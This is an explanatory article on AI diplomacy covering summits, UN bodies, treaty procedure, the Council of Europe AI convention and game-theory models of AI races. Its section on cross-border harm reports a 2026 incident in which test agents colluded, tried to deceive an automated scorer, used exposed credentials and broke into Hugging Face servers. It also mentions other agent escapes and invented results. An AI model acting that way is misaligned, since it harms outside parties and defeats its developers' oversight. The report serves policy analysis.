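# AI diplomacy: why governments seek international agreement on AI, and how the AI summits and United Nations processes work

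## What AI diplomacy is and how it began

AI diplomacy is the effort by governments to agree on how companies and states should develop, test and use artificial intelligence (AI). Diplomats pursue it at summits, at the United Nations (UN), in smaller groups such as the G7 group of rich democracies, and in private talks between governments. The present phase began in November 2023, when the United Kingdom brought governments and AI companies together at Bletchley Park. South Korea, France and India have since hosted further summits in the series, and the UN has set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting where its members discuss the subject. Nearly everything these meetings have produced is voluntary, because governments chose to write kinds of text that are not legally binding.

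### What diplomats can produce

Summits usually produce a declaration, a text that governments endorse politically. Canada's Department of Justice defines a declaration as a generally non-binding instrument that states do not sign and ratify, although reporters and officials often speak of countries "signing" one. A government that endorses a declaration and then ignores it breaks no law, though it risks some embarrassment if others notice. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, negotiators often choose the word "declaration" to show that they are stating aspirations and not taking on duties. However, a text with that title can still be binding. Britain and China's 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong is a treaty, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which its drafters did not mean to bind anyone, may have later become binding as customary law.

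All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, so its resolutions carry more weight than summit texts, but they are legally only recommendations. Only the UN Security Council can pass resolutions that bind member states. The Assembly can, however, direct the UN itself, for example by creating a new body.

A treaty is a written agreement that its parties intend to bind them under international law, and it takes several steps to make:

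1. Negotiators adopt a text. At a conference called for the purpose this takes two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule.
2. Governments sign. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet commit a state to the contents, but it does oblige the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.
3. States ratify, which is their formal consent to be bound. The interval gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the laws it needs.
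4. The treaty enters into force, usually once a fixed number of states have ratified.

According to the United Nations guide, a treaty can require certain states to ratify it before it takes effect, so negotiators could prevent an AI treaty from taking effect until the United States and China ratify it. Governments can also start with a general treaty and add stricter duties later, as they did for the ozone layer with a framework convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The first treaty devoted to AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights, opened for signature in September 2024.

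A standing institution has staff, a budget and a mandate that outlast any one meeting. Governments can found one by treaty, as they did with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the treaty then binds its members. They can also found one by resolution, which is quicker because no parliament has to ratify it. The UN General Assembly used a resolution to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI on 26 August 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*). A body created by resolution can publish findings, but no government has to act on them.

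### Consensus and votes

The Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus, which means without a vote, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. A state can dislike whole paragraphs, let the text pass and explain its reservations in a speech. But if a single member asks for a vote, there is no consensus, even if the other 192 agree on every word. Delegations try hard to avoid a vote because a non-binding resolution depends on goodwill, and a government that voted against a text has little reason to carry it out. So they negotiate over wording for hours, and the compromises needed for consensus can leave a text vaguer than its sponsors wanted.

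When the Assembly does vote, each state has one vote. Most matters need only a simple majority. The United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly* lists exceptions that need two thirds, including recommendations on peace and security, budget questions and certain elections.

The Assembly has decided AI matters both by consensus and by recorded vote. It adopted its first resolution on AI by consensus in March 2024, with 125 co-sponsors according to IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, a survey by an Indian defence research institute. When the Assembly had to appoint the 40 members of the Scientific Panel two years later, the United States asked for a recorded vote, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* shows. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent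 International Scientific Panel* reports that the vote was 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 members took no recorded position. The appointments went ahead because no state has a veto in the Assembly.

At the AI summits, the host negotiates a text and each government decides whether to sign it, without a vote. A state that objects can decline to sign, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris in 2025.

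### Frontier AI and the institutes that test it

Much of this diplomacy concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 no longer does. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, draft a contract and answer questions about chemistry. Governments focus on these models because new abilities, including dangerous ones, tend to appear in them first, and because few companies can afford them. In *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, Finland's foreign minister put Meta's spending on chips in 2026 at around $125 billion, more than Britain or Germany spent on defence the year before, and said Meta was still struggling to catch up.

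An AI safety institute is a government body that tests such models, for instance to check whether one could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Britain announced the first at Bletchley Park, and ten countries and the European Union agreed in Seoul in 2024 to link theirs in a network. Several have since changed their names, including Britain's, which became the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institutes are useful to diplomats because, as Valtonen argued, a government that cannot test a model independently has no real way of knowing whether to trust it.

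### Before 2023

Governments had been writing texts on AI, mostly about ethics, for several years before the Bletchley Park summit. IDSA traces this to the period between 2016 and 2018, when companies, universities and campaign groups published dozens of sets of principles, 61 of them in 2018 alone. None of these principles came with any means of enforcement. Reports of racial profiling by software, the first death caused by a self-driving car and the Cambridge Analytica scandal over political advertising had drawn attention to AI ethics.

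The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted the first AI agreement between governments in May 2019. Under its principles, AI should respect human rights and be transparent and safe, and someone should be accountable for its results. A month later at Osaka, the G20 group of large economies, which includes China and other countries outside the OECD, endorsed similar principles. Most countries in Africa and the Asia-Pacific still have not signed up to the OECD principles.

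The Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of a 2018 G7 initiative and started work in June 2020, was meant to turn such principles into joint projects. India joined, but the partnership left out China, and IDSA also faults it for having no way to hold anyone accountable for carrying out the projects. In 2021 UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, adopted a recommendation backed by a far wider membership. It put human rights first, devoted a chapter to gender and called for AI that preserves languages and traditional knowledge. It also had no means of enforcement, and the United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time.

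Before 2023 there was already a fair amount of agreement on paper. It dealt mainly with problems in how organisations use AI, such as bias, opaque decisions, loss of privacy and lost jobs. It hardly covered the risk that people might misuse much more capable models or lose control of them.

### What changed in 2023

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months millions of people, including government ministers, had tried a general-purpose model. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should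 be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed that too, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The second statement was awkward for governments to dismiss because the companies building the technology had signed it. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announced plans for a summit in June. The G7 had already opened talks at Hiroshima in May, and these produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI.

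Switzerland will host the next AI summit in June 2027 at the Palexpo centre in Geneva, back to back with the UN telecommunication agency's yearly AI for Good meeting, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*.

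| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models |
| May 2023 | Scientists and company heads issue the one-sentence statement on extinction risk |
| October 2023 | G7 publishes the Hiroshima principles and code of conduct |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park |
| March 2024 | General Assembly adopts its first resolution on AI |
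| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit; companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| July 2024 | General Assembly adopts a resolution on capacity-building in AI |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature; UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact |
| January 2025 | First full International AI Safety Report appears |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris |
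| 26 August 2025 | General Assembly creates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue |
| February 2026 | General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi |
| July 2026 | First Global Dialogue, Geneva |
| 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, planned for New York |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit |

### Who speaks for a state

Under Article 7 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can perform every act needed to conclude a treaty by virtue of their office. A technology minister signing a treaty normally needs "full powers", a document in which the state names that person as its representative. A declaration doesn't require full powers, and governments have been free to send whomever they like to the AI summits.

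Governments have often sent their leaders to the AI summits. Sunak and South Korea's president co-chaired the Seoul summit, and Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi co-chaired the one in Paris. A leader can commit a government on the spot and can get a company's chief executive to attend. A technology ministry usually handles the preparation. Britain's science and technology department organised the Bletchley Park summit, and India's electronics and information technology ministry ran the one in New Delhi. Safety institutes talk directly to one another about how to test models.

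Switzerland shows how many offices can share the work. In June 2025 the government assigned two departments to prepare a summit, the foreign department and the one for environment, transport, energy and communications, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). By January 2026 the communications department had taken the lead. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) says that department completed the preparations "with the support of" the foreign department. The organising team comes from the Federal Office of Communications and the foreign department, according to digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*.

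In August 2026 the Swiss government put the scientist Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, in charge of the whole Geneva AI summit project. The announcement, the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), also gives the economics department a role and estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. President Guy Parmelin had offered Geneva as host when leaders met in New Delhi, while the environment minister, Albert Rösti, whose department also covers communications, spoke at the first Global Dialogue, as Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports.

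Even in a supporting role, a foreign ministry has skills and connections that a technology ministry would struggle to replace. It employs professional negotiators who understand how changing a verb can alter an agreement. It has permanent missions in New York and Geneva, where UN resolutions take shape over weeks of informal talks. It can also offer support on an AI text in return for something in trade or defence. Conversely, a country's other interests can influence its position on AI. IDSA suggests that Britain may have declined to sign the Paris statement partly to avoid antagonising the United States. That is a guess about motive. Britain said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with the harder questions of national security.

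Foreign ministries mainly lack technical staff, and Finland's has openly sought help. Each Finnish ministry handles AI in its own field, according to a memorandum by the Finnish government (2025), and Foreign Minister Valtonen has had a special representative for international technology questions since August 2025. In 2026 the minister also appointed an outside group to study what AI means for Finnish foreign and security policy. The Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Valtonen to appoint expert group* lists the members, including Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, the China specialist Janka Oertel and professors of computing and economics. The ministry supplied the secretariat. Outside experts can have their own interests in the subject, and the group's chair, Patrik Gayer, is an executive at NestAI, a Finnish company that makes AI for defence.

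The group delivered its report on 30 November 2026, according to the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Asiantuntijaryhmä luovutti ulkoministeri Valtoselle raporttinsa Suomen aseman vahvistamiseksi tekoälyn aikakaudella* (2026). The report advises Finland against building its own large general-purpose model and suggests other ways to gain bargaining power, such as making companies that want land for data centres compete on how much research they promise to do in the country. The group argues that a few companies that control models, chips and computing power now rival states in influence, and that Finland should therefore open a "virtual embassy" with no fixed address and appoint an ambassador to deal with them, the Taiwanese news site UDN reports in *芬蘭搶AI籌碼 專家籲用地換研發投資、小國共組安全算力*. Denmark has had a technology ambassador since 2017.

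## Deciding whether to seek an international agreement, and with whom

A government considering an international agreement on AI has to work out what the agreement would do that its own laws can't. Supporters give five main reasons for an agreement: AI developed in one country can harm people in others, competition makes developers less careful, one country with lax rules can undo the efforts of the rest, most countries have no say over a technology that affects them, and companies find it costly to follow many different sets of rules. A government's reasons affect which partners it needs. If it cares only about the cost of differing rules, it needs little more than common technical standards, but if it fears a race, it needs the other countries in the race to join.

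### Harm across borders and the Hugging Face break-in

Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, point out that a company can train a model in one country and release it in a second, and the model can then do damage in a third. They doubt that national rules alone can cope with this. In Paris in November 2026, a group of policymakers, researchers and AI developers similarly stated that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

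The best-documented case to test this against happened in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a long series of actions on a computer by itself. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a string of data, the "flag", as proof. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, and a colleague from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives this sequence:

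- **8 July.** OpenAI started experiments with tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Some had tasks that were impossible, because the weakness they had to exploit did not in fact let anyone in. While looking for a way to cheat, some agents noticed traces of the others in the store from which they all downloaded software, and they began leaving messages there.
- **9 July.** The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags. But they believed, wrongly, that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they worked together on deceiving the scorer.
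- **10 July.** One agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. The agents hoped to find other runs of the same test on the platform, with clues about how the scorer worked.
- **11 July.** The agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers hand over unrelated data. By the afternoon they were running their own commands on those servers.
- **13 July.** Hugging Face cut off their access.

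About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

The break-in is strong evidence that a company can lose control of its agents and that this can harm outsiders. Besides breaking into Hugging Face, the agents got into a computing environment that someone else had rented from the cloud company Modal, and used it to reach the internet more easily. The incident is weaker evidence that such harm crosses borders. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both headquartered in the United States, so American law could in principle have dealt with most of the episode, and none of the seven questions that METR agreed to answer concerned other countries.

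A clearer cross-border case emerged on 23 September 2026, when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia can prosecute people who break into its computers, but its officials have no power to inspect a laboratory in California to check how the company confines its agents.

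METR's experience suggests that a foreign government would depend heavily on the company even to learn what happened. OpenAI chose which dates METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that it noted any removal that mattered to its conclusions. The agreed scope excluded whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else, how far the security breach went and how good OpenAI's safeguards were. METR took no payment and praised OpenAI for its openness, but its researchers were there at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed to matters that the company had still not disclosed.

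An agreement could give governments affected by an AI incident a right to prompt notice and an outside investigation. They would probably use it more than once. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading developers' AI agents, including escapes from test environments and invented results.

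### Competition, lax rules and unequal influence

Developers who fear losing a race have a reason to skip precautions. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing trades some safety for speed and leaves society less time to adapt. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any kind of thinking at least as well as the most competent people.) *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) adds that a race encourages states to move resources from research on controlling AI to research on making it more capable. Companies also cite the race to oppose rules on other subjects. OpenAI, for example, has argued that restricting the use of copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. A government acting alone can't remove this pressure, because it comes from what the government expects others to do.

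Strict rules in nine countries may achieve little if developers can carry on in a tenth. How serious this problem is depends on how many countries could host the work. Katzke and Futerman think that only rich states with AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories could be the first to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. In that case, a handful of governments could close this loophole together. But the number of countries able to host the work may grow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a follower can copy a leader's progress by training on the answers of the leader's model or by stealing the model, and that better chips and algorithms will eventually make huge data centres less necessary. An agreement among the present leaders might therefore work for some years and then need more members.

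The argument about having a say comes mostly from people outside the leading AI states and companies. In The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, five former presidents and prime ministers, scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Kenya's technology envoy reject the idea that AI is a race between a handful of countries or companies. They want a more inclusive dialogue in which the United Nations has an essential role. The signatories don't speak for governments, so speeches at the UN are a better guide to what states want. The Center on International Cooperation reports that speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, compared with only five delegations four years earlier. Control, accountability and fair access were prominent themes. However, a state that wants access to AI and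 a state that wants to slow it down can both complain of having no say, so the speeches are evidence of wide interest but not of support for any particular agreement.

Incompatible rules are a more ordinary problem, because a company that has to test the same model in different ways for different regulators pays for each test and may delay the model's release. The Paris Call asks for predictable regulation and for common standards and methods of evaluating frontier models. Common methods would also help governments that can't afford to develop their own. But each government would still decide what result is good enough, so common methods would do little to stop a race.

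### A game with two states

Whether an agreement can restrain a race depends on what a state gains by breaking it. Suppose two states each choose whether to race or take care, with payoffs invented for illustration. If both take care, each gets 3. If one races while the other takes care, the racer gets 4 and the careful state gets 1. If both race, each gets 2.

In this game, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. So both states race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use very similar payoffs to describe how supporters of racing see the world, then argue against that view.

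A promise to take care doesn't help here, because each state still gains by breaking it. The agreement has to change the payoffs. Suppose the other parties punish a racer by cutting off trade or computer chips, which lowers the racer's payoff by 2. Racing against a careful rival now brings 2, less than the 3 from taking care, and racing against a racing rival brings 0, less than the 1 from taking care. Taking care is therefore the better choice in both cases. Any penalty larger than 1 would work, provided the racer expects it to be imposed.

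Now suppose that racing can also cause a disaster in which each state loses 10, whoever caused it. The disaster might be a loss of control over an AI system, or a war that begins when one state attacks another's data centres to stop it from winning. The probability is 20% if one state races and 25% if both do, so each state's expected loss is 2 in the first case (20% of 10) and 2.5 in the second (25% of 10). The right-hand column shows the original payoffs minus these losses.

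| What the states do | Payoffs without the shared loss | Payoffs with the shared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races | Racer 4, careful state 1 | Racer 2, careful state −1 |
| Both race | 2 each | −0.5 each |

If the rival takes care, a state now does better by taking care too, since 3 is more than 2. If the rival races, the state still does better by racing, since −0.5 is more than −1. The situation is therefore stable whether both take care or both race. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone helps but can each catch a hare alone. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma and think it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. According to *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), players in a stag hunt refuse to cooperate out of fear, while players in a prisoner's dilemma refuse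 out of both fear and greed.

In the second game, each state mainly needs assurance, meaning good reason to believe that the other will take care. With these numbers, a state should take care if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will. Inspections can provide that confidence without any penalty, even if they are far from perfect. Katzke and Futerman make the same point about superintelligence. They think the gap between the good and bad outcomes is so wide that states could tolerate a fair amount of doubt. But the arrangement can still collapse if a false alarm pushes one state's confidence below a third, because that state will race and the other will follow.

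States disagree about which game they are in because nobody knows the size of the loss. If the probabilities stay the same and the loss is below 5, racing is always the better choice, as in the first game. Between 5 and 20, the game is a stag hunt, and the confidence a state needs that its rival will take care falls from 78% when the loss is 6 to 11% when it is 15. Above 20, a state should take care even if its rival races. Governments may disagree just as much about the value of winning. Someone who thinks the winner could dominate the world will put the racer's payoff far above 4. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put it lower than supporters of racing do, because rivals could steal the winning model or sabotage the project before its owner gained a lasting lead.

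Disagreement about the danger can cause a race. Suppose one state thinks the loss would be 10 and the other thinks it would be 3. The second will race whatever the first does. The first would take care if the second did too, but it can see that the second won't, so it also races. Inspections would not help, because they would only confirm that the second state is racing. The two governments would first need to agree on the evidence about the danger, or the first would have to offer the second something that made taking care worthwhile.

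### Objections to an agreement

Some governments see an agreement as a loss of sovereignty. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that talks between countries about AI must not turn into "global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. The usual reply is that a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and that each gives up some freedom in exchange for limits on the others. This is a good answer for rules about reporting or testing, but it is less convincing for inspections. Katzke and Futerman cite work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring close enough to prove compliance can also expose military secrets.

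Katzke and Futerman accept that this makes arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed, because the same systems do civilian and military work. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence, because a project to build it would look different from ordinary AI development and the economy would not yet depend on it. They admit that the two would be harder to tell apart if developers no longer needed the largest data centres.

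A second group of critics fears that negotiators will write rules before anyone understands the technology. Supporters of racing add, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report, that slowing development may also slow safety research, because researchers learn most from the most capable models and can use them as assistants. The Elders and their co-signatories reject the claim that technology moves too quickly for governments to regulate, but its speed does make regulation harder. Shamir and Khullar cite METR's finding that the length of the tasks agents could handle was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow roughly tenfold in the two years that the Council of Europe's negotiators spent on their AI convention. Negotiators can reduce the problem by starting with duties that don't go out of date when models improve, such as reporting serious incidents, and leaving technical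 limits to a body that can revise them.

An agreement can also favour whoever is ahead when it takes effect. A large company can afford lawyers and safety tests more easily than a new competitor can, and a limit on further development would preserve the current ranking of both companies and states. Exempting smaller developers solves the problem of compliance costs, but a state that hopes to catch up will still want something in return for accepting a limit.

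Governments that think in terms of national security give the most weight to the objection that holding back would help their rivals. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, a state believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance that a rival will build one if it holds back. It considers these two outcomes equally bad. A state that cares above all about its own survival will then build the system, even though it knows that it is risking human extinction. It would hold back only if an agreement could bring the chance that the rival builds one below 10%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a state that races makes its rivals more likely to race too. Writing in 2025, they did not think that a true race to AGI had started. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

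Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss an alternative to agreement, proposed by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in which states would deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. Deterrence needs no treaty and might give states more time. But it works only if each government believes that the others will carry out the threat, and a mistaken belief about what was happening in a data centre could lead to a missile strike. This risk would be greater if projects were well defended, because missiles would be the only threat that still worked. Racing also increases the risk of war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether racing or deterrence is more dangerous.

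Finally, a government may choose to rely on national law instead. Shamir and Khullar describe Britain, the United States and the European Union (EU) all turning to national or regional AI plans in 2025, with more emphasis on growth than on safety. A government can set conditions for every product sold in its market, including foreign ones, as the EU does with its AI Act. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a company's internal test. If a country regulates only what companies sell to its citizens, its rules do not cover a test that goes wrong abroad. It can punish the company afterwards if the company has assets there, or ask the company's home government for help. An agreement would give it a right to that help.

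### A small club or everyone

A small group of similar governments can usually agree faster than a large one. Shamir and Khullar make the case for the G7, whose members largely control the supply of advanced AI and already cooperate on security. They suggest starting with joint research on testing, shared intelligence about attacks that use AI, coordinated export controls and fuller disclosure by companies under the G7's existing code of conduct. They argue that none of this would require a member to give up a competitive advantage.

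Trust also becomes harder as the number of states grows. Suppose a state in a stag hunt will take care only if it expects every partner to do the same, and it is 90% sure of each one independently. It is then 90% sure of success with one partner, 59% sure with five, and only 12% sure with twenty. This calculation includes only states that are able to race, so adding a hundred countries without frontier AI companies would slow the negotiation without making a race any more likely.

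A club may leave out countries whose cooperation it needs. The G7 does not include China, so a G7 agreement can't settle a race between American and Chinese companies. Countries outside a club also have little reason to follow rules they didn't help write, and may suspect the members of protecting their own industries. A universal body such as the UN can claim to speak for the people AI affects, and it gives small states a vote. But each additional government brings its own demands, and the powerful ones can stay away. *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, an article by a political scientist in The Loop, compares a possible UN treaty on AI with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

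Which partners a government needs depends on the agreement's purpose. A limit on training the most capable models is nearly useless unless all of the few states that host such training join. A system for warning about dangerous incidents needs information from the same states, but every country should be able to receive the warnings because any could be a victim. Safety institutes can agree on test methods in a small group and let others adopt them. Governments have pursued several arrangements at once. In autumn 2026, the Center on International Cooperation listed coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the UN's processes.

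### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, falls between a club and a universal treaty. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. A committee began studying the idea of a treaty in 2019, and a second took over in 2022 to write the text. According to the Council of Europe, all 46 members took part, along with its five observers (Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See and the United States), the EU and six other states (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay). China and India did not take part. Sixty-eight representatives of campaign groups, universities, companies and other international organisations also participated.

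The convention requires its parties to ensure that AI systems respect principles such as equality, privacy and accountability. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get enough information to challenge a decision, and must be able to complain to an authority. Governments must assess the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and be able to ban particular uses. The convention contains little about the dangers that dominate debates on frontier AI, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control.

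Negotiators found it hard to agree on how the treaty should cover private companies. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had always wanted it to cover them. The final text applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's rules directly or take "other measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. The Assembly regretted that the convention does not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, and an article in The Loop calls the choice a get-out clause. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links the treaty's coverage of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it.

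Three of the convention's parties and signatories have chosen different ways to cover private companies, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies. The EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose to take other measures, which it did not specify. A company working in all three places could therefore face three sets of rules under the same treaty.

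The exemptions for security are wider. A party doesn't have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence altogether, which the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions criticised, according to the American Society of International Law. Research and development are also exempt, unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the convention's coverage of a similar incident might depend on whether it put personal data or another protected interest at risk.

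GPPi's *Global AI regulation at a time of transformation* (2026) describes the convention as a mixture of ambition and compromises made for the sake of consensus. Those compromises were made even though most of the negotiating states were democracies and China did not take part. An article in The Loop therefore finds them discouraging for the prospects of a binding UN treaty, and expects that UN efforts may not produce one at all. But the convention is also very broad. It covers every kind of AI in every public service, and many governments have security agencies or companies that such rules would affect. A treaty about one narrow danger might need fewer exemptions, even with more difficult partners.

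Governments signed the treaty quickly but have been slow to ratify it. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Ukraine. The latest was Albania, which signed in June. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026, and none of its 27 member states had signed separately. Of the non-European states that helped to negotiate the text, Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru had not signed. Any country can apply to join, but admission requires unanimous approval, according to the legal site LexBlog.

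The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, suggests two reasons for the delay: the domestic work that ratification requires, and the Conference of the Parties, which would start operating once the treaty is in force. This body of government representatives would interpret the treaty and monitor how states carry it out. It could not impose penalties, but over time it could turn vague principles into definite expectations.

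A government that has signed the Council of Europe's convention can already present itself as a supporter of the first binding treaty on AI, although the treaty is not yet in force. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose work Portfolio describes, calls this "expressive hard law" because the treaty is binding in form but for now mainly lets states express their support. According to the Council of Europe, the treaty takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, it could not enter into force before April 2027.

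## Holding a summit on a narrow agenda: Bletchley Park and Seoul

In 2023 the British government had about five months to organise a new kind of summit. Matt Clifford, an investor in technology start-ups, and Jonathan Black, a civil servant on academic leave, led the preparations as the prime minister's representatives. Both came from outside the responsible ministry. Formal talks with other governments and with AI companies began only in September, for a meeting on 1 and 2 November. Britain made agreement easier by limiting the subject and the guest list and keeping the agreed text general enough for both the United States and China to accept.

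### Choosing the subject and the guests

The organisers focused on frontier AI and two ways it might do great harm. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, describes these as misuse, such as in a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, where an advanced system no longer follows human values and intentions. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to national policy and to existing work at the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7.

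Six days after the summit, Clifford explained its timing to Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023). OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, and he expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. He said that larger investments had produced more capable models, but even the developers could not predict what a particular model would be able to do. Once it was released, almost anyone would be able to use it, including people who wished Britain harm.

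Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, added that only the companies building these models were testing them, and that only governments could properly assess dangers to national security. He did not want to rush into regulation and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. A summit about evidence and testing suited a government with that view. It also addressed subjects that earlier agreements on AI had mostly left out.

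The organisers planned for about 100 participants. Clifford said this was because Bletchley Park is small and a focused discussion needed far fewer people than a UN climate conference, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). About 150 people came, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

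The official guest list, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 27 governments besides Britain's, seven international organisations, 46 academic and civil society bodies, and 40 companies and industry groups. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of those 40 had their headquarters in the United States. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African governments on the list.

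### The dispute over inviting China

Foreign Secretary James Cleverly defended the invitation to China by arguing that Britain could not keep people safe from AI if it excluded one of the leading AI countries, HuffPost UK reported. Sunak agreed that no AI strategy could be serious without at least trying to involve all the leading AI powers. Liz Truss, his predecessor and fellow Conservative, wanted him to cancel the invitation. In a letter that The Independent quoted, she argued that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control and that no reasonable person would expect China to keep an agreement made at such a summit.

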